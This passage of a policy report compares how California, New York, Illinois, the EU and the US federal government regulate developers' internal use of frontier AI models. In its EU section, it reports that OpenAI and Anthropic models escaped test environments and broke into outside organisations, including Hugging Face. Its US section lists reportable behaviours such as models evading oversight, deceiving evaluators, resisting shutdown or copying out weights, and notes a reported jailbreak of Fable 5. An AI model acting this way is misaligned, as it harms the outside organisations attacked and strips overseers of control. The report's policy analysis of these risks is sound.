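
The Assembly committee had approved an earlier, stricter version of the bill by 10 votes to 0. When the bill returned on 11 September 2025, the committee's analysis listed the ways legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The table shows the changes that matter most for internal use.

| Subject | Earlier version | Version before the committee in September |
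|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments of internal models | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | Actual harm required, except for deception by a model |
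| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |

The duty to report on internal use survived these changes, but the public lost access to the reports. The committee still thought the duty "particularly important", because the most serious risks may emerge well before release and the transparency reports cover only released models. Legislators evidently found it easier to keep the duty in the bill once only a small group of officials would read the internal-use reports.

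Dropping the audits was a larger concession because California also removed, at the same time, the outside readers who might have caught a developer's mistakes. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which SB 53 was meant to put into effect, had recommended "trust but verify", but the bill lost much of the verification.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's analysis supports this in general but does not link each change to a particular company, so it can't establish who insisted on confidentiality. It does show that the result was acceptable to the bill's sponsors (Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) and to supporters including AI safety groups, labour organisations and Anthropic. The Silicon Valley Leadership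 Group and the Chamber of Progress were still listed as opponents. Three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill unless it was amended further, though some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

The amendments produced a bill that one leading developer and several safety organisations could support and that Newsom was willing to sign, though they did not win agreement across the whole industry.

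### New York's RAISE Act before and after its rewriting

New York's legislature passed a bill that was much closer to SB 1047. Its original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, except for training or developing the model, evaluating frontier models or complying with the law. The bill prohibited any deployment that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

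As with SB 1047, the ban would have covered using a model to write the company's ordinary software, and probably using it to help build its successor. The exception for development refers only to "the frontier model", while the exception for evaluation adds "or other frontier models", so a court could have concluded that the legislature meant to exempt testing other models but not developing them.

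The original bill also required the developer, before the first such use, to adopt a written safety protocol, publish a redacted version, put appropriate safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Like SB 1047's protocol, it had to address the danger that someone could use the model to create another model. The Attorney General could, on request, read the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.

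The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Reportable incidents included the theft of model weights and the critical failure of a company's controls, even if nobody had been hurt, as long as the incident provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, even if they had no sales. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction or a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

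As under SB 1047, the developer would have judged for itself whether the risk was reasonable, so this was still not an approval system.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that the law firm Davis Polk describes as a condition of her approval. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The criticism had some basis, since the bill did not define an "unreasonable" risk or "appropriate" safeguards. The legislature could have answered it by defining those terms, but it removed the ban instead.

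Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original text and substitutes provisions that mostly follow SB 53 word for word. "Deploy" now means making a model available to a third party. The new text drops the ban on unreasonable risk and the clause on injunctions, and it sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It has no whistleblower protections like those in SB 53.

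In rewriting its bill, New York gave up a rule that would have limited internal use in exchange for regular reports on that use, which the original bill did not require. The new version requires the same summaries as California's law, every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule.

New York's version of the California model is somewhat stronger in its administration. An office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, administers the act. The office must agree to any departure from quarterly reporting, whereas California lets developers choose their own schedule. It may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. It can also adopt rules that require more reporting or publication. This power could let New York specify what a useful summary contains without a new statute, though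 it would be hard to interpret it as a power to ban anything.

Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. The law now uses California's definition of an incident, however, so the state will hear promptly about fewer kinds of event than the original bill covered.

One new provision makes large developers register, which is a much weaker requirement than approval, though it can look like a licence at first. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the office, and the words "develop" and "operate" cover internal models. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, but contains no evidence about safety. The act gives no ground for rejecting a complete statement, and a company that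 operates without one risks a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any fees it owes.

The state opened an online portal for these registrations on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the list will name only the companies, not their internal models. It therefore only partly addresses Kwon and Casper's objection that regulators can't find out for themselves which internal systems exist.

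### Audits in Illinois

Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, it made Illinois the first state to require developers to hire independent auditors.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, its definition of catastrophic risk and its ten subjects for a framework. Its definition of "deploy" also excludes internal use. Large developers must send summaries of their internal risks to the state's emergency management agency every three months, or on another schedule the agency accepts. They must report critical safety incidents to both the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours. Like the rewritten New York law, the Illinois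 act neither bans unreasonable risk nor creates a power to stop a model's use.

The audits and the duty to publish a framework both begin in 2028. Each year, an outside auditor will examine whether a large developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety.

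Developers must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents they have published. To protect secrets, they may require the auditor to read the material on their premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

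Illinois's audit requirement fills a gap in how SB 53 covers internal use. In California, a developer might promise to test every internal model for attempts to evade oversight, then not do it, and nobody outside the company would notice unless an employee spoke up. An Illinois auditor could ask to see the test results. The public would also learn something about how the company treats its internal models, because part of the audit report is public even though the summaries are not.

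However, the auditor checks whether the company has kept its own rules, so a company with poor rules could pass. METR went further in its voluntary review at Anthropic and formed its own view of how dangerous the models were, which the Illinois act doesn't require anyone to do. An annual audit may also find a problem long after the company has moved on to another model. The only sanction is again a civil penalty, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

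The politics of SB 315 suggest that compromise on mandatory audits was possible. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The news publisher CNHI reported that lawmakers had modelled it on the California and New York laws at the urging of industry lobbyists, who wanted a "de facto" national standard. Later amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. The radio station Rewind 93.5 reported that these amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the safety group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. Anthropic, a leading developer, was involved in working out the terms of audits in Illinois less than a year after California had removed them to satisfy opponents.

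The table compares the laws, with the original RAISE Act included to show what New York gave up.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, original RAISE Act | New York, rewritten RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does "deploy" include the developer's own use? | No | Yes, except for the model's own training or development, evaluation and legal compliance | No | No |
| Ban on unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No | No |
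| Published safety rules that cover internal use | Yes | Yes, for use that counts as deployment | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Regular summaries of internal risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
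| Court order to stop use | Not in the act | Yes | Not in the act | Not in the act |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and notes that their core elements are influencing a possible federal bill. All three state laws already let federal rules replace some or all of their requirements. In California and New York, a developer could follow approved federal rules on incident reporting instead of the state's, but would still have to send the summaries of internal use. Illinois would let approved federal rules replace its whole act. Those rules would need equivalent incident reporting and audits, but the act doesn't expressly require them to include summaries of internal use, so the state could stop receiving those summaries.

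### Sharing the confidential reports

From January 2027, the same companies will send confidential summaries to three state governments. Most other states will receive nothing, although a theft or loss of control inside a California company could harm people anywhere in the country. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to start because its financial regulator administers the RAISE Act, which already allows the regulator to send incident reports and summaries to other government bodies.

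The sharing clauses in the California and Illinois laws cover incident reports but not summaries of internal use, and both states restrict access to the summaries to people with a specific need to know. New York could send a summary to Cal OES, but Cal OES might therefore be unable to send one back. If it could, officials could check whether a developer had described the same model in the same way to each state, which would be a modest test of accuracy in the states that have no auditors.

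Wider sharing also puts the reports' confidentiality at risk. New York's act exempts them from its own public records law even after the office has passed them on, but the receiving state's records law would presumably decide whether a journalist there could obtain the copy. A developer that expected disclosure might write less in its summaries, so New York would need firm assurances from other states before sending them anything.

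## The European Union: reports to a regulator that can also restrict a model

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers report to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission can demand the evidence behind a report, test the model, fine the developer and order it to take the model off the European market. Its AI Office does this work for general-purpose models. As in California, New York and Illinois, developers need no approval before they train a model or use it internally. However, the Act is a product law, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model used only inside the company that developed it.

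### Duties that begin before release

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that a very capable model seriously harms health, safety, rights or society on a large scale. The Act presumes a model carries this risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, estimates that 5 to 15 developers worldwide exceed the EU threshold.

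A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it. According to the European Commission's guidance *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, this duty applies while the model is still in development. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before its training ends. None of the three American state laws requires developers to list their unreleased models. After notifying the Commission, the developer can continue without waiting for a reply or approval.

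Article 55 of the Act contains the main safety duties. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and other security breaches, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The developer must consider risks from developing the model as well as from selling or using it, so if the Act covers a model, its developer has to consider sabotage and loss of control inside the company.

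LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty to report serious incidents relies on a definition that legislators wrote for AI systems with a specific purpose and didn't adapt when they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so a model could break into another company's computers without triggering the duty.

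The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that also treat serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, including cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights. On this reading, a developer would have to report a serious theft of weights even if nobody had been hurt, which California doesn't require. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission is the only enforcer of these rules and says it will follow the guidelines. OpenAI reported its models' attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. As LawAI notes, the Act also allows the Commission to share some of what it learns with American regulators, which could help with the patchy exchange of reports between American states.

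### The Code of Practice

The Act gives few details about how to carry out these duties. Those are in a Code of Practice published in July 2025, which developers may sign to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way and can expect more questions from the Commission.

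The Code's safety and security chapter requires a signatory to write a Safety and Security Framework, similar to the one California requires, and give it to the AI Office. The framework explains when the company will test its models, how much risk it will accept and what safeguards it will use. The tests must take place at chosen points throughout a model's life, not only before release. A company that follows the Code should therefore learn something about a model's dangers while only its own staff can use it.

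The chapter also requires a Model Report, which details one model's risks and safeguards and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. The AI Office would learn much more about internal use from this report than from a general framework. But the company must submit it only when it places the model on the market, which may be months after staff began relying on the model. For a model used only internally, the framework remains the main document, as Kwon and Casper point out. The Code has no equivalent of the quarterly summaries of internal risk that California requires.

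The Code has stricter rules for reporting incidents than California's law. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, compared with California's usual 15 days. It must report a breach even if its model caused it only indirectly.

### Whether the Act covers a model used only inside a company

The rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. A company does this when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A separate provision excludes research, testing and development before that point, except testing in real-world conditions.

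On the narrow reading, the rules don't apply to a company that keeps a model to itself, because it supplies the model to nobody. The law firm Weil answers the question of whether the Act covers a general-purpose model used only internally with "Generally, no", based on the Commission's guidance and recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The answer changes if the model is essential to a product or service that the company offers, or if its use affects people's rights. In either case, the company has the same duties as any other provider. The law firm Freshfields likewise notes that the Commission includes use for internal processes among its examples of how a model can reach the market.

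These conditions could cover much of frontier developers' internal use. Claude models write most of the code that Anthropic merges, and some of that code presumably runs the service that customers pay for. A model that helps design a commercial model, or produces training data for it, also contributes to a product. A developer could reply that "essential" means the company couldn't provide the product otherwise, and that its engineers managed without the model a few years ago. That reply becomes less convincing as fewer people do the work unaided. The argument for coverage is weak, however, when the company uses a model only in experiments.

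In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, in the legal magazine Lawfare, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may cover models never released publicly and that companies cannot assume it doesn't. Andrš raised the question because an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack, and because AI that builds its own successors would often work inside a company.

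Several provisions support the wider reading. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and Kwon and Casper think a general-purpose model comes within its scope once the company builds it into such a system. The exemption for scientific research applies only when research is the system's sole purpose, which a company would struggle to claim for a tool that also writes commercial software. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use. Pistillo also examines the objections and finds this research exemption particularly complex.

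The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". According to LawAI, some legal writers reconcile this with the market rule by arguing that a model intended for the EU market must comply throughout development, but that enforcement has to wait until its launch. This reading would cover the months of internal use before a release, but it wouldn't clearly cover a model that the company intends to use only internally.

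The dispute became practical in summer 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into outside organisations. Some lawyers say the research exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, since the Act is "product legislation" and these models had not formally entered the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking, however, suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

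LawAI adds that a report about a released model may also have to cover an internal one. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released while the incident was under way, also took part in the Hugging Face attack. LawAI argues that if Sol's part was reportable, the relevant information had to include the internal model, even though that model could not have triggered the duty alone. A future incident might involve only internal models, and this argument would not cover it.

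The strength of the case for coverage depends on what the company does with the model.

| Internal model | Argument that the Act applies | Argument that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Already on sale in the EU, and also in use by the developer's staff | The developer has placed it on the market, and its duties last until it retires the model | The internal version may differ enough, for instance by lacking safeguards, for the developer to call it another model |
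| Still in testing, with an EU release planned | The Commission applies the duties from the start of the large training run | The Act excludes most research and testing before release, and enforcement may have to wait |
| Never sold, but in use to build products | The model may be essential for providing a product to customers | The developer could provide the product without it |
| Never sold, and in use only for experiments | The model may affect people's rights, or act on computers in the EU | Nobody outside receives the model, and the research exemptions fit it best |

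The last kind of model is the hardest for the Commission to regulate and may be the most dangerous. OpenAI said it did not intend to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. No court has yet ruled on the Commission's reading of the law, so a developer that disagrees can refuse to follow it and defend its own reading in court.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. It can require a developer to provide documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Office may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations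 and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets the procedure for these evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine.

If a developer's account seems implausible, the EU regulator can demand the test results and then examine the model. Cal OES has no comparable powers under SB 53.

Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

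*Article 93* also allows the European Commission to request that a developer reduce a systemic risk, restrict a model's availability on the market, or withdraw or recall the model. Although the Article uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and end the matter.

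The Commission can use all of these powers only after a developer has acted. A company may start using a model internally on the day it notifies the Commission, and it may release the model without waiting for approval of its Model Report. The Commission can step in later if it learns of a danger and has the staff to examine it. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission had asked for another 38. Christoph cites the policy group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

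### Enforcement so far

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a developer's practices and ask for improvements. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, on subjects including security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which directly concerns internal practice.

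The Commission's tone sharpened as more incidents emerged. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission. That month the Commission also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the break-ins. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, Constantin writes, citing Euronews.

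By late November the Commission was asking the two companies for more detail on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to proceed to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to check them.

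The Commission had not announced any of those steps by 6 December 2026, so its power to restrict a model remained untested. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

### Whether an order could reach internal use

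Restricting or withdrawing a model mainly affects its supply to other people. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* quotes the Act's definition of "making available on the market", which concerns supply in the course of a commercial activity. If the Commission ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, European customers would lose access, but the company's engineers in San Francisco could probably keep using it for research.

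A request to reduce risk could go further, because nothing in Article 93 limits such measures to a model's use by customers. The Commission might tell a developer to cut an internal model off from the internet or stop it from starting training runs. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that one possibility was restricting internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems. The Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It would also have to show that the Act covers the model. Both would be difficult for a research model in California that nobody in Europe can use, though an attack on European computers would strengthen the Commission's case.

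Article 93 has another limit. It allows the Commission to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mostly with documentation, copyright and representation in the EU, but it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If a developer fails to assess the risks of an internal model, the Commission can seek a fine, but it would probably need the evaluation before it could change how the company uses that model.

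The companies' European sales give the Commission some influence even where its legal authority is doubtful. A developer facing a large fine or the loss of European customers over one model may agree to change how it handles others. Under the procedure for binding commitments, a developer could offer limits on its internal models, and the Commission might accept them without a court having to decide whether the Commission could have imposed them.

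## The US federal government in 2026: voluntary access and one forced withdrawal

In June 2026 the US federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, although no US AI law gives it the power to take a model off the market. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI. The European Commission has a written power to take a model off the market but had not used it by early December 2026.

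Most federal action in 2026 concerned the release of models. The table shows how far each measure covered a developer's internal use, and who could refuse permission.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Does it reach internal use? | Who can say no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on voluntary government access | Only if a developer chooses to consult the government about a model in development | The developer |
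| 12 June | Export-control order against Anthropic | Yes, for employees who are foreign nationals | The Commerce Department |
| 25 June | House bill on reporting incidents and dangerous capabilities | Yes | The developer, unless an agency acts under another law |
| 26 June | Government request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | No | OpenAI on paper, the government in practice |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Yes, at least during training | The developer and its board |

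### The executive order of 2 June

The order followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The government already had some access to unreleased models. On 5 May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary agreements to test models before release, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

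An earlier draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he disliked the text. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead over China. The version he eventually signed allows up to 30 days.

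The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how the access would work. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

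The 30 days count back from a planned release, so a model that a company intends to keep for itself has no date to count from. A developer could still consult the government about such a model, but the tests cover only hacking, not whether the model might sabotage its developer's research or greatly speed up work on its successor.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer covers development as well as release, so the section can't support an approval system for internal models either. The legal site Just Security points out that the order cites no statute, and that courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme without one. But the disclaimer limits only the frontier-model section, and another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, one of which the Commerce Department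 soon used.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable the models for all customers to comply. The directive itself did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

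The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government had given it only verbal evidence. This account comes from a company with a product to defend, but the government published no case to compare it with.

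The directive's focus on foreigners probably reflects export law more than the government's aim. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay "locked down" until the government strengthened its own defences. Transformer concludes that officials wanted to block Fable for everyone and knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it.

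The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but its letter did not mention Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). It removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), but he did not say what a model must do to meet that standard.

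### What the order changed inside Anthropic

The order did apply to internal use. Anthropic said in its statement that the order covered "foreign national Anthropic employees", and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) describes it the same way.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June indicates how export law produced this result. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models, "including deemed export". Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. The rule therefore treated an engineer with a foreign passport at Anthropic's San Francisco office much like a customer abroad. For 18 days, part of a frontier developer's internal use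 needed a government licence, a requirement that none of the laws in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union imposes.

It is less clear what happened to employees who were US citizens. The directive, as Anthropic described it, did not cover them. The company said both that it was disabling the models for "all our customers" and that it was removing access for "all users", which might include its own staff. An employer usually knows its employees' citizenship, so Anthropic could have kept the models running for American employees. Foreign employees could presumably go back to its other models, which were unaffected.

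Export control would be a poor tool for stopping dangerous internal use. Mythos 5 could lawfully have continued to write code and run experiments at Anthropic as long as only US citizens worked with it. The directive also named only two models, so restricting a successor in training would have required a new order. The directive might have reduced the risk that a foreign employee would steal or misuse a model, but an American employee could do the same, and a model could sabotage research whatever the nationality of the engineer in charge.

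The episode may still change how developers organise their work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider internal controls to check the nationality of people who use their models. A company with many foreign researchers now has reason to plan for suddenly losing their help with its best model.

### The House reporting bill

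On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that addresses internal use more directly. His office argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the country had "no clear and formal mechanism" for learning when something goes wrong with an advanced model. Moran is listed as the only sponsor, and the bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026).

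The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about any of the following:

- a model that tries to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, get around safeguards or resist shutdown
- the theft of model weights, an attempted theft with a credible chance of success, or a model's attempt to copy out weights without permission
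- capabilities that could seriously help someone carry out cyberattacks or obtain weapons such as biological or nuclear ones
- evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety
- a near miss that only luck or someone outside the company prevented.

The Secretary would decide which models the act covers and could add categories by regulation. The duties would apply to anyone who "develops or trains" such a model, regardless of their revenue or whether they release it. A company that kept its best model for its own research would therefore have to report.

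The bill would also give the government earlier warning than California's SB 53. It covers attempted theft and dangerous abilities before they cause harm, while most of SB 53's incident categories require actual harm. It covers automated AI research too, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk largely leaves out.

The bill does not define "unprompted", and the word could undo much of this. Developers mostly tell their models to do research, so a company could argue that even a model that ran most of the company's experiments had been prompted to do so. The Secretary could probably close the gap by regulation, since the bill allows new categories relating to serious harm to national security or public safety.

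The reports would be confidential and exempt from public-records laws. The Secretary would have to tell congressional leaders and certain committee chairs about an imminent danger within 48 hours and about other reports within 30 days. A developer that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day a violation continued. The Secretary could also issue subpoenas and inspect records, powers that SB 53 does not give Cal OES.

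None of this would let the Secretary stop a model. The Attorney General could ask a court to end a violation of the act, but only failing to report would be a violation, not using a dangerous model. The act would encourage companies to be frank by barring federal, state and local governments from using the reports to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the act itself.

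However, the bill makes another exception for using a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. The reports would go to the department that had just shut down Fable 5. On a plain reading, the department could learn of a danger from a developer's report and then issue another export-control order, so the bill might not make companies feel as safe about reporting as it is meant to.

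A later House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is closer to the state laws. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, large developers would publish frameworks covering their decisions about internal use and undergo yearly independent audits of their compliance.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI had told the government which partners were taking part. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a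 broad release.

OpenAI had no legal duty to wait. But Anthropic had reportedly declined a similar request, and the government had responded with an order that carried criminal penalties. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, argues that these penalties made the voluntary framework coercive in practice.

The request, as OpenAI described it, concerned only who outside the company could use GPT-5.6. It left out use inside the company, which was a significant gap because the attack on Hugging Face also involved an internal research model that no customer could use.

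The White House finished the framework for voluntary access by its deadline of 1 August, an official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Three days later it met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), which also reports complaints from smaller laboratories. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the document and that only a select group of companies would know the details. The framework leaves out open models, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026).

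*The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article (Conner, 2026), notes that two months later the public still did not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. It was also unclear whether a participating developer may share its models with other governments. This matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* adds that further training can change what a model can do without pushing it over a threshold based on computing power. It recommends pairing any threshold with a way to detect such changes. Otherwise, a regulator could clear an early version of a model and miss the more capable version that staff are using a month later.

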